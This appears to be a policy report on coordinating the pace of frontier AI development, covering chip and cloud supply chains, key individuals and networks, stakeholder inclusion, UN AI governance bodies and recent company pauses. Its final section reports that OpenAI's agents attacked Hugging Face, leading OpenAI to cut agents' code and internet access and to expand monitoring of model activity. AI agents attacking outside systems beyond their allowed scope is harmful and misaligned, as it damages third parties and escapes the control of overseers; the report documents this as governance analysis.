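Several companies have more than one role, though the simple graph gives each organisation only one. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web. That would make the largest designer of AI chips the owner of a major distributor of open-weight models. Nvidia also develops its own models, and in 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, whose models run partly on Nvidia chips.

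Google has even more roles, as a frontier developer, chip designer, cloud provider and investor in Anthropic, which rents Google's computers and competes with its models. Google also supplies its own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), through Oracle and Crux AI, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). If Google cut off Anthropic's computing power, it would hurt a rival but lose a large customer and reduce the value of its own investment. Anthropic could reasonably doubt that Google would enforce any agreement between them neutrally.

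Developers now also supply one another. SpaceXAI has rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, and its parent, SpaceX, also rents capacity to Google. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that SpaceX and Anthropic have both entered the top ten cloud providers for the first time. *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (ChannelNews, 2026) puts SpaceX's share at 3 per cent and Anthropic's at 2 per cent. The chipmaking equipment supplier ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral in 2025 and owns part of the company.

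A map can give each company one entry that lists its several roles, and label each arrow between companies with the type of link (sale, rental, loan or shareholding) and the amount involved. The planner can then check whether a company that looks like an outside enforcer would gain or lose from the outcome.

### How developers could get round the suppliers

Custom chips are the most immediate alternative to Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to around five million Nvidia H100s, and its own TPUs provided almost four million of that. This weakens Nvidia's control of the frontier, because a leading developer can now do without Nvidia's chips.

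But Google still depends on the rest of the supply chain to make TPUs. Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) attributes strong demand for advanced chipmaking partly to Nvidia-style processors and TPUs. Designers of custom chips also share suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes a custom processor from the American company Broadcom with six high-bandwidth memory modules. Custom chips therefore shift power from Nvidia to foundries, memory makers and design partners.

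China's domestic chips depend on less of the supply chain. Chinese suppliers have reached 41 per cent of the country's market for AI accelerator servers, and Huawei leads them with 812,000 units, according to BTW Media. Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed, which may overstate their real performance. As Chinese developers switch to domestic chips, American suppliers lose the leverage they had from being able to withhold theirs.

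For now, this mainly weakens control over developers behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly one million of the 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold worldwide. Their share had fallen over time. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but SpaceXAI was using only about 615,000. China's chips were divided among many companies, but if Beijing had made them pool their chips, a single Chinese project could have had as much computing power as some American frontier developers.

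Smuggling adds to China's total, but Epoch AI's 5 per cent figure excludes it. Grunewald and Fist, whom Epoch AI cites, estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though this number is very uncertain. That is about half of one per cent of the world stock. It could make a real difference to a follower or a small secret project, since OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, but closing the gap with the largest American companies would take millions of chips.

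Better training methods are a more lasting problem, because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a fixed score at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a model that takes 80,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years.

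Improved methods mostly help followers. A developer with more chips can use the same methods and stay ahead, as long as extra computing power still produces better models. But improved methods would undermine a long pause even at the frontier. To hold everyone at today's level of capability, a limit on computing power would have to fall by half every eight months, and it would eventually cover machines that thousands of ordinary businesses own. The eight-month estimate may exaggerate how much small developers gain. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the improvement appears only in very large training runs.

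Developers could also spread training across several sites, which makes it harder to find by looking for one huge building. This is already practical for large companies. Broadcom sells a networking chip designed to connect more than a million processors across data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Distributed training still requires chips, so suppliers could limit the frontier by controlling sales. It mainly weakens inspections of individual sites, and it could help a follower hide a project in many small ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that frontier training might not always require many thousands of advanced chips. If it stopped requiring them, suppliers would lose much of their control over the frontier as well.

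Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. A well-funded newcomer could rent or buy some of the rest even if chip makers refused to sell to it directly, so a limit on new chips alone would take years to have much effect.

That slack may not last. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and increase theirs a third faster than everyone else. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as factories produced new chips, so TSMC, the memory makers and ASML would have more control over the pace of frontier AI development than they have now.

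## The view that individuals and expert communities matter most

If TSMC or ASML ever slows frontier AI development, it will be because particular executives, or the officials who license the companies' exports, chose to slow it. Laboratories and ministries also act through a few people. Some writers therefore want planners to map the people who make these decisions and the experts they trust.

Duettmann and colleagues argued for this view in their 2018 white paper. Individuals are freer to act than government agencies, which tend to be slow and bureaucratic. A Chinese professor can write to an American one today, while their two governments might need months to agree on an agenda. Researchers can also influence companies by choosing where to work. If respected researchers refuse to join a company they consider reckless, others notice, and the company finds it harder to hire. People who already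 trust each other can also keep talking when their institutions can't. The white paper recommended small private meetings with particular officials over large media events, and a community of experts and decision makers who could coordinate quickly if they had to.

Duettmann and colleagues hoped that scientists' informal safety norms would gradually become regulation, but thought social pressure alone was probably too weak for AGI. People usually follow norms when little is at stake, but it was unclear whether they would do so when the stakes are very high and there is no chance to learn from mistakes. It was also unclear whether researchers outside the West would be free to protest.

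Choosing an employer on principle can also backfire. A departure may hurt a careless company, but researchers who leave sometimes start a rival, which adds another competitor. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

### Whom to include

| Kind of person | Example | Reason to include them |
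| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives and controlling shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes at Meta | They can postpone a training run, and a controlling shareholder can't be outvoted |
| Board members | OpenAI's directors | They can dismiss a chief executive |
| Heads of research and safety | Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, Anca Dragan at Google | They advise on whether a model is safe, and their resignation would alarm outsiders |
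| Senior officials | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng | They lead the US–China talks on AI |
| Independent evaluators | METR's staff | They see unreleased systems and can report on them |
| Scientists trusted by several sides | Yoshua Bengio in Canada, Andrew Yao in China | They can bring together people whose governments are rivals |
| Organised employees | Staff who sign a joint letter | They can refuse work or leave together |

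Evaluators have the least formal power of anyone in the table. METR can't order a company to do anything, but it has influence because developers give it access and many outsiders believe its reports. These can conflict, since a developer may not renew access after a harsh report and readers may dismiss a lenient one. So a planner should record who can end an evaluator's access and who pays for its work.

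### The OpenAI board dispute

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is a good test of whether formal power is real power. A non-profit board controlled the company, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission, whatever investors wanted. On 17 November, four of the six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, the chair, from the board. RTÉ reported that Sutskever later testified he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". In public, the board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it.

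Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. It soon announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department (Good Morning America, 2024), and said that other OpenAI staff could join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. On 21 November, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

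The employees and Microsoft each made the other's threat credible. Hiring two men would not have emptied OpenAI, and the staff would have had less leverage without an employer ready to take them all. They could have continued similar work at Microsoft, which had plenty of computing power and rights to much of OpenAI's technology. Money may also have influenced them, because many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A planner could have seen the danger by asking who could leave and where they would go, but one who looked only at OpenAI's legal structure would have expected the board to win.

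The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dispute for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but it gave key stakeholders no advance notice and did not expect to destabilise the company. WilmerHale also said that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", a verdict in which the new board had an interest. The point about notice is easier to accept because the revolt supports it.

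WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how employees would react if a board ordered a pause. People who would resign because a popular boss was fired might accept a pause they thought necessary. Still, the board's authority to pause research, which *Advanced AI governance* lists among developers' levers, would achieve little if most of the staff could move to a company that won't pause.

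### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option to do so later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

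In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests that some saw a risk in using their names. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Sutskever.

The companies' responses varied, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. OpenAI said it agreed that AI development might need pacing and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

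Planners should record the letter as an appeal to government by staff and managers together, not as workers putting pressure on reluctant employers. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already called in June for a way to coordinate a pause, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

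The signatories of the 2026 letter also promised no action, whereas in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave within days if the board didn't give way. The 62 signatories from Meta are a tiny share of its workforce. The letter shows what many influential people want, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if their employers refused.

The letter may also have helped by making its signatories' views known across companies. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. An engineer who would support a slowdown may keep quiet if she believes her counterparts at other companies would carry on. She has less reason to believe this once hundreds of them have signed the same statement.

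Employees had used this approach earlier in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Anthropic refused. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to refuse too, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. They argued that the government's pressure worked only if "none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

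Any effect of the employees' July letter on policy is harder to trace. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged developers to coordinate on the pace of frontier AI development. They wrote five weeks after the employees did, but they were also worried about the summer's AI hacking incidents.

### Epistemic communities

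In a 1992 article on how experts influence international policy, the American political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who can speak with authority on a policy question. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Haas thought such groups had most influence when governments were uncertain, because officials who don't understand a problem turn to experts.

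Peter Haas's best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean. In *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), he found that an international clean-up plan gave ecologists and marine scientists more influence inside their own governments. They used that influence to win stronger controls, and policies became more similar across countries that were otherwise at odds. The evidence isn't conclusive, because governments that already wanted cleaner water may have been more willing to listen to ecologists.

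The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* don't yet fit Haas's definition. They share a worry but disagree about the remedy, so an official who asked them for advice would get several incompatible answers. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sawyer signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

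### Pugwash and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts or former officials of different countries. One example is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. At a meeting in 1962, American and Soviet participants suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory to reveal secret nuclear tests. That December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept three such stations.

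This is unusually good evidence of influence, because a specific technical idea appeared in a leader's offer within months. But the test-ban treaty the two sides signed in 1963 used no such stations.

Pugwash may have had a larger effect on missile defence. During the 1960s, American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would push each side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders at first rejected this, but in 1972 they signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives the scientists part of the credit. They don't deserve all of it, because American officials had made the same argument directly and the defences were expensive and unreliable.

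Evangelista also argued that, because the Soviet system was centralised, few outsiders could reach the leader, but a leader they persuaded could change policy quickly. The same may well be true of China today.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, follow a similar model. Bengio, Yao and other senior scientists from China and the West meet and publish joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. These thresholds resemble the red lines, but the idea may have come from elsewhere, since Anthropic had published its own thresholds in 2023. So far there is good evidence that these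 scientists can agree with one another, but little evidence that they have changed a government's policy.

Brian Tse, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, suggested at a 2019 meeting (written up by Duettmann and colleagues) that contacts between Chinese and foreign AI developers could continue despite tension between their governments, because researchers everywhere share practices and values. An obstacle recorded in his session was that American officials were scrutinising academic exchanges with China, partly because they feared that even well-meant technical discussions might damage national security. Governments can limit such contacts by refusing visas or warning their scientists to stay at home.

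Individuals can matter because of their official ties as well as their freedom. Soviet scientists attended the Pugwash conferences with their government's approval and reported back to it, which is partly why their conversations could affect policy. A scientist with no official ties can speak more openly but may have nobody to report to, so planners need some people of each kind.

### Turning a list of people into a network

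Baum's 2017 survey found that many AGI projects were connected through deliberate collaboration or shared staff. Duettmann and colleagues took this as a sign that the field was fairly cooperative. A planner can look for such ties by making a table with a row for each person and a column for each organisation, then marking each role a person holds. The number of people with marks in both of two organisations' columns gives the strength of the tie between them.

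For example, the *"AI watch list" email* that Millership (2017) sent on behalf of GoodAI listed four people, each with a role in all three of GoodAI, its General AI Challenge and the AI Roadmap Institute. A planner who counted the three organisations separately would give this one group three times its proper weight.

Adding dates shows how people move. Several people who attended Foresight's meetings in 2018 and 2019 also signed the employees' letter of 2026.

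| Person | Affiliation at the meeting | Affiliation on the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catherine Olsson | Google Brain (2018) | Anthropic |
| Melody Guan | Stanford University (2018) | OpenAI |
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind (2018) | Google |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind (2019) | Anthropic |

Krakovna's apparent move is only a difference in labels, because Google owns DeepMind. Leike's row leaves out his job at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, so a planner who compared only these two lists would miss his ties there.

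Joint papers are another source of ties, but these ties need weighting. Two people who write a paper together almost certainly know each other, whereas a paper with 100 authors creates 4,950 pairs, many of whom may never have spoken. A common correction divides each tie by the number of co-authors each person has, so a pair counts as 1 on a two-author paper and about 0.01 on a 100-author paper.

American law generally bars anyone from serving as a director of two competing companies, so the absence of a shared director is not evidence of how well two developers get on.

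A tie can also be hostile. A network based on shared history would place Elon Musk and Altman close together because they co-founded OpenAI, but Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI for betraying its founding purpose. A judge dismissed his claims this year after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Each tie on the map therefore needs a note on whether the two people still cooperate, although storing such details about named people is sensitive.

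Networks are most useful for finding brokers, the people who connect groups that would otherwise have little contact. Suppose three people at company A all know one another, as do three at company B. The only link between the companies is an evaluator, E, who knows one person at each, so the companies would lose contact if E left. There are nine ways to pair someone from A with someone from B, and the shortest route between every pair runs through E, which gives E a "betweenness" score of nine in network analysis.

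Now suppose the planner learns that two of the others, one at each company, are old friends. Most pairs have a shorter route through that friendship, and E's score falls to two (a pair with equally short routes through E and through the friends counts as half). Missing one friendship made E look far more important than she was, and friendships are among the hardest ties to find in public records.

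A high score also doesn't mean that a broker can pass messages. METR evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, which puts it between them on a network diagram. But each company decides what METR may see, and METR would soon lose that access if it told one company the other's secrets. It could still help both by designing a test that each would trust.

### Objections to mapping individuals

The most obvious objection is that people change jobs. Tasha McCauley attended the 2019 meeting as an OpenAI director. She had joined the board in November 2018 and resigned after Altman's return, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), so a planner who relied on her would have lost the link to the board. Planners can reduce this risk by having at least two contacts in each organisation and recording people separately from their posts. Someone who moves may become more useful because she understands both employers,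 though confidentiality agreements may limit what she can say.

Critics also say that planners who map individuals mistake access for influence. In June 2024 Xi Jinping publicly answered a letter from Yao and praised his two decades of work in China. This shows that Xi respects Yao, but not that he takes Yao's advice on AI. To claim that someone has influence, a planner should be able to point to a decision that would probably have gone differently without that person. Khrushchev's offer of automatic stations comes close to meeting that test.

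A harder problem is that agreements based on personal trust may not outlast the people who made them. Trust can get an agreement started, but the agreement needs a written text and institutional support to survive. The test-ban treaty of August 1963 owed a good deal to the understanding Kennedy and Khrushchev reached after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy died that November and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him the following October, but the treaty is still in force. The American and Chinese leaders' unwritten understanding on human control of military AI lacks the protection of a treaty.

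## The view that people affected by AGI must be included

Some people want planners to include everyone who bears the risk of AGI, or at least someone who speaks for them. A planner might map a few thousand executives, officials, suppliers and scientists at most, while an accident with AGI could harm billions. Most people who have to live with a treaty play no part in writing it, and those who hold this view argue that an agreement made without the people at risk may be unjust and may not last.

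Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion, of which the developers would bear $1 billion, and an extra month of testing would lower its probability by one percentage point. On average, that month would save the developers $10 million and everyone else $990 million. If the delay would cost the developers $200 million in lost sales, they will leave the extra month out of their agreement, although including it would make the world as a whole about $800 million better off. The developers could therefore keep every promise to one another and still expose outsiders to a danger that was cheap to reduce.

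### The moral argument and the practical one

Whether outsiders deserve a say is a separate question from whether leaving them out will backfire. Donaldson and Preston (1995) drew this distinction for companies in *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation*. Instrumental stakeholder theory holds that a firm does better when it attends to its stakeholders. Normative stakeholder theory holds that stakeholders' interests matter in themselves. A descriptive theory, such as the salience model, only reports how managers behave. Donaldson and Preston noted that these claims need different kinds of evidence, and they treated the normative one as the core. *Triadic Stakeholder Theory Revisited* disputes this, arguing that their normative claim has little moral substance. A planner can use the distinction without settling that dispute.

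The practical argument for including affected people is that coordination depends on consent, expertise and compliance, which they can withhold if excluded. For example, a country might refuse to sign an agreement, a nurse might not share what she knows about how a hospital's AI system goes wrong, and another country might host a developer that wants to escape the rules. Researchers can test each of these claims against evidence. But the argument gives no reason to include people who have nothing to withhold, and they may have the most to lose.

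The moral argument also covers people without power, because it is based on how an agreement could affect them. The difficulty is deciding whom to exclude. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that who is affected depends on what is decided, so a rule that includes everyone possibly affected would include nearly everyone. A planner needs some threshold, such as a risk of grave or irreversible harm, but for AGI even that may include everyone in the world.

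People at risk also have an interest in an early agreement. If a year of consultation delays safety testing by a year, they bear the extra danger. A defender of the moral argument can answer that a right to be heard is weaker than a right to veto an agreement, and that hearing people needn't take a year.

### Who speaks for each group

Billions of people can't all attend a meeting, so in practice including them means choosing spokespeople. A planner can ask each spokesperson for evidence that they represent the people they claim to represent.

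| Group | Possible spokespeople | How to check the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers | Unions, professional associations | Count the members in the affected jobs; ask how they chose their leaders |
| Users | Consumer organisations, citizens' assemblies | Compare their positions with a random survey of users |
| Civil society | Campaign groups and coalitions | Ask who wrote the position, who paid, and which members disagreed |
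| Countries without frontier developers | Governments, regional blocs | Compare the bloc's statement with its members' own statements |
| Future people | Ombudsmen, researchers, campaigners | Examine the argument, since nobody can ask the people concerned |

The International Labour Organization has had to settle who represents workers since 1919. Each member country sends a workers' delegate to its conference, and the government must choose that delegate in agreement with the country's most representative unions. The conference can reject a delegate by a two-thirds vote. In 1921 the largest Dutch union federation complained that the government had chosen a candidate supported by three smaller federations. The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with the government the next year, because the three together had more members than the largest one. Counting members works less well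 for AGI, since many of the office workers whom AI may replace don't belong to a union.

Users are harder to organise. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Developers can track how they use a product, but using a chatbot doesn't mean approving of the race to build its successor. A random survey of 1,000 users would measure their opinions to within about three percentage points, but many respondents would be thinking about the question for the first time. That is an argument for a citizens' assembly, whose randomly chosen members hear evidence before they decide.

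Governments have the best formal claim to speak for their countries, but a bloc's joint statement can hide disagreement among its members. Uruguay's representative spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, in a UN debate on AI in February 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) points out that the bloc's statement at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July never mentioned human rights. Uruguay's own statement called for AI grounded in human rights law.

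Governments may also have different priorities from their citizens. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the July meeting. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that only governments put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This doesn't prove that governments misjudge their publics, because the organisations that write to the UN aren't a random sample of the public.

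Campaign groups face the same doubt. The Global Network Initiative published *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), a joint assessment of the July meeting by five civil society coalitions. Google and Microsoft were founding members of the Initiative. That isn't evidence that either company influenced the report, which is critical of industry, but a planner should record such ties for campaigners as well as companies.

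Nobody can ask future people whether they agree with those who claim to speak for them. A campaigner for a pause can say that future people need protection from extinction, and a developer in a hurry can say that they need the cures AGI might bring. A planner should treat both claims as arguments about consequences. In Wales, an official called the Future Generations Commissioner speaks for future people and can make recommendations to public bodies, which must publish a response and give reasons if they decide not to follow them. The commissioner still has to guess what future people would want, but the public can read both the commissioner's reasoning and the public bodies' reasoning.

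### The Nuclear Security Summits

The best evidence for the practical argument comes from a series of four summits, started by President Barack Obama in 2010, on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. The White House invited 46 countries to the first, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, and the group later grew to 53. The Institute for Security Studies' *A timely end for Obama's Nuclear Security Summits?* observes that the United States alone chose which countries to invite. This made consensus much easier but left many other states feeling excluded.

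The resentment surfaced in Vienna, at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where nearly every country is a member. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador there and now the agency's head, said in 2016 that diplomats couldn't even mention the summits. Delegations that had not been invited would object, and he asked why they should "receive instructions from a club of 53 nations". The Diplomat's *Why the Nuclear Security Summit Alone Won't Stop Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) took him to mean that the exclusivity crippled the agency's ability to coordinate nuclear security work. Matchett (2018) found that several states had blocked any mention of the summits in IAEA statements, even where other countries may have agreed with the substance. The dispute over who was invited hindered the spread of technical measures that were not themselves very controversial.

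The choice of whom to invite did not cause every setback. Russia was invited to the last Nuclear Security Summit but did not attend. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* links Russia's absence to the collapse of its relations with the US over Ukraine in 2014.

The summits also achieved a good deal. A 2005 amendment strengthening the main treaty on protecting nuclear material came into force in May 2016, after ratifications had quadrupled since 2009, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). It needed 102 ratifications, nearly twice the number of countries at the summits, and the last came from Nicaragua, which had never been invited. Uninvited states were evidently willing to adopt a treaty that had been open to them from the start, and objected more to endorsing a text that others had written. A small group of AI powers could therefore probably reach a first agreement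 alone, but if they wanted a body with wider membership to carry it out, they would do better to let that body draft part of it.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted by consensus, created the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel of 40 members. Anyone could apply for the panel through an open call. More than 2,600 people did, and three UN bodies reviewed the applications, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The Secretary-General then recommended a list of members, which had to balance regions and sexes and include no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest.

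The Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* recounts that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating the panel's experts, and that richer countries strongly opposed this. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, used to negotiate for the developing countries. He notes that four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. The limit on affiliations allows this because it applies to each employer separately.

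The General Assembly voted on the list as a whole in February 2026. Ukraine objected to a Russian member whom it linked to a state-owned bank, but it could not reject him alone, so it abstained. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

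The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July and plans a fuller one in 2027. It included only findings with broad scientific support, and its mandate doesn't let it prescribe policy, so it can describe the dangers of a race but can't call for a pause. The panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Such a country might gain more from having a few trained evaluators than from being included in governance talks.

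### What the Global Dialogue has produced

Any UN member can attend the Dialogue, and other organisations can sign up to speak. More than 3,000 people attended the Geneva meeting on 6–7 July, including delegations from 163 countries, and over 1,000 organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk! reports attendance above 4,200.

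Formal access still favoured people who could get a visa and pay for the trip. The five civil society coalitions reported that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a role and that other participants had few chances to engage governments directly. They asked for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

The two chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divide in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None is a limit on how fast anyone develops AGI. The resolution also excludes military AI, so the Dialogue can't take up the understanding between the American and Chinese leaders on human control of military AI.

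The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists diplomats from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as chairs of the next meeting, which is in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because the resolution requires them to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities. Other groups can contribute but have no part in the final decision. So far the Dialogue has let many countries state their views but has not changed any frontier developer's plans, and American opposition makes it unlikely to do so soon.

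### The cost of adding parties

When every party has a veto, agreement quickly becomes less likely as the group grows. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them accept it is 77 per cent with five parties, 36 per cent with 20, and about one in 4,000 with 163. The true odds are better because governments influence one another and negotiators revise their drafts, but they still worsen with each added veto.

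Including more parties also adds subjects to the agenda. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argued that the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park had "bloated", and that safety, once the main topic, now competed with promises to spread AI faster. Yet it also reported worries that the 2026 summit in India was sidelining civil society. This suggests that a meeting can be too crowded to agree on much and still leave out the people inclusion was meant to help.

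Adding a subject to a negotiation can sometimes help, though. EJIL: Talk! found that access to AI technology was the theme most likely to yield commitments at the UN. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. A country that might otherwise host an unregulated developer could accept a similar bargain over AI.

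### Including people in stages

A planner can avoid most of the extra vetoes by giving different parties different rights at different times.

| Stage | What a party can do | What it costs the negotiators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation | Send evidence and receive a published reply | Some weeks of work |
| Observer status | Attend, read drafts and speak | Less privacy |
| Review | Examine the results after a set period and demand a response | Pressure to revise the agreement |
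| Vote | Help approve or reject changes | A smaller chance of agreement |

For an agreement on testing frontier models, unions and user groups might be consulted at first, and countries without frontier developers might start as observers. Those countries could gain a vote once they were asked to enforce any of its terms.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, grew in roughly this way. Two dozen countries signed it in 1987. China and India stayed out until its members agreed in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and both joined within two years. The 1990 changes also required separate majorities of developing and developed countries to tighten the limits whenever members failed to reach consensus. Every UN member eventually joined. But China and India had leverage, because their growing industries could have undone everyone else's cuts,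 so their success is little evidence of how a group without such power would fare.

Staging also gives the founding members an excuse to stop at consultation. Sherry Arnstein, an American planner, warned in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that consultation is a token gesture if officials have no duty to act on what they hear. One safeguard is to set the date of each later stage in the first agreement, when the founders still need outside support.

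Timing matters more for AGI than it did for ozone. A review in 2029 could tighten the rules on testing, but it couldn't undo an open-weight release from 2027. Irreversible decisions therefore need the widest consultation before they are made, even if only a few people have a vote.

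## Which actors have been able to slow AI development

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic made most of the decisions that delayed frontier AI work in 2026. The US government also took one of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days, and has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. For each case, a planner needs to know who decided, who or what pressured them, what stopped, for how long, and whether rivals carried on.

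News reports use the word "pause" for several different things. A company can stop pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference and continue the other two. In pretraining, usually the first stage, a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Inference is running the trained model, for staff or for customers.

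### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company also slowed down because of early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout (Fortune, 2026).

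Extra monitoring has continued to slow some of OpenAI's work since the pause ended. The company now monitors much more of its models' activity, and estimates that this takes computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored work itself uses. With a fixed number of chips, it can do only about 83 per cent as much of that work (1 ÷ 1.2), so a ten-week job would take twelve. Over a year, this could delay OpenAI more than the two-week pause did, though the overhead varies a lot and applies only to monitored work.

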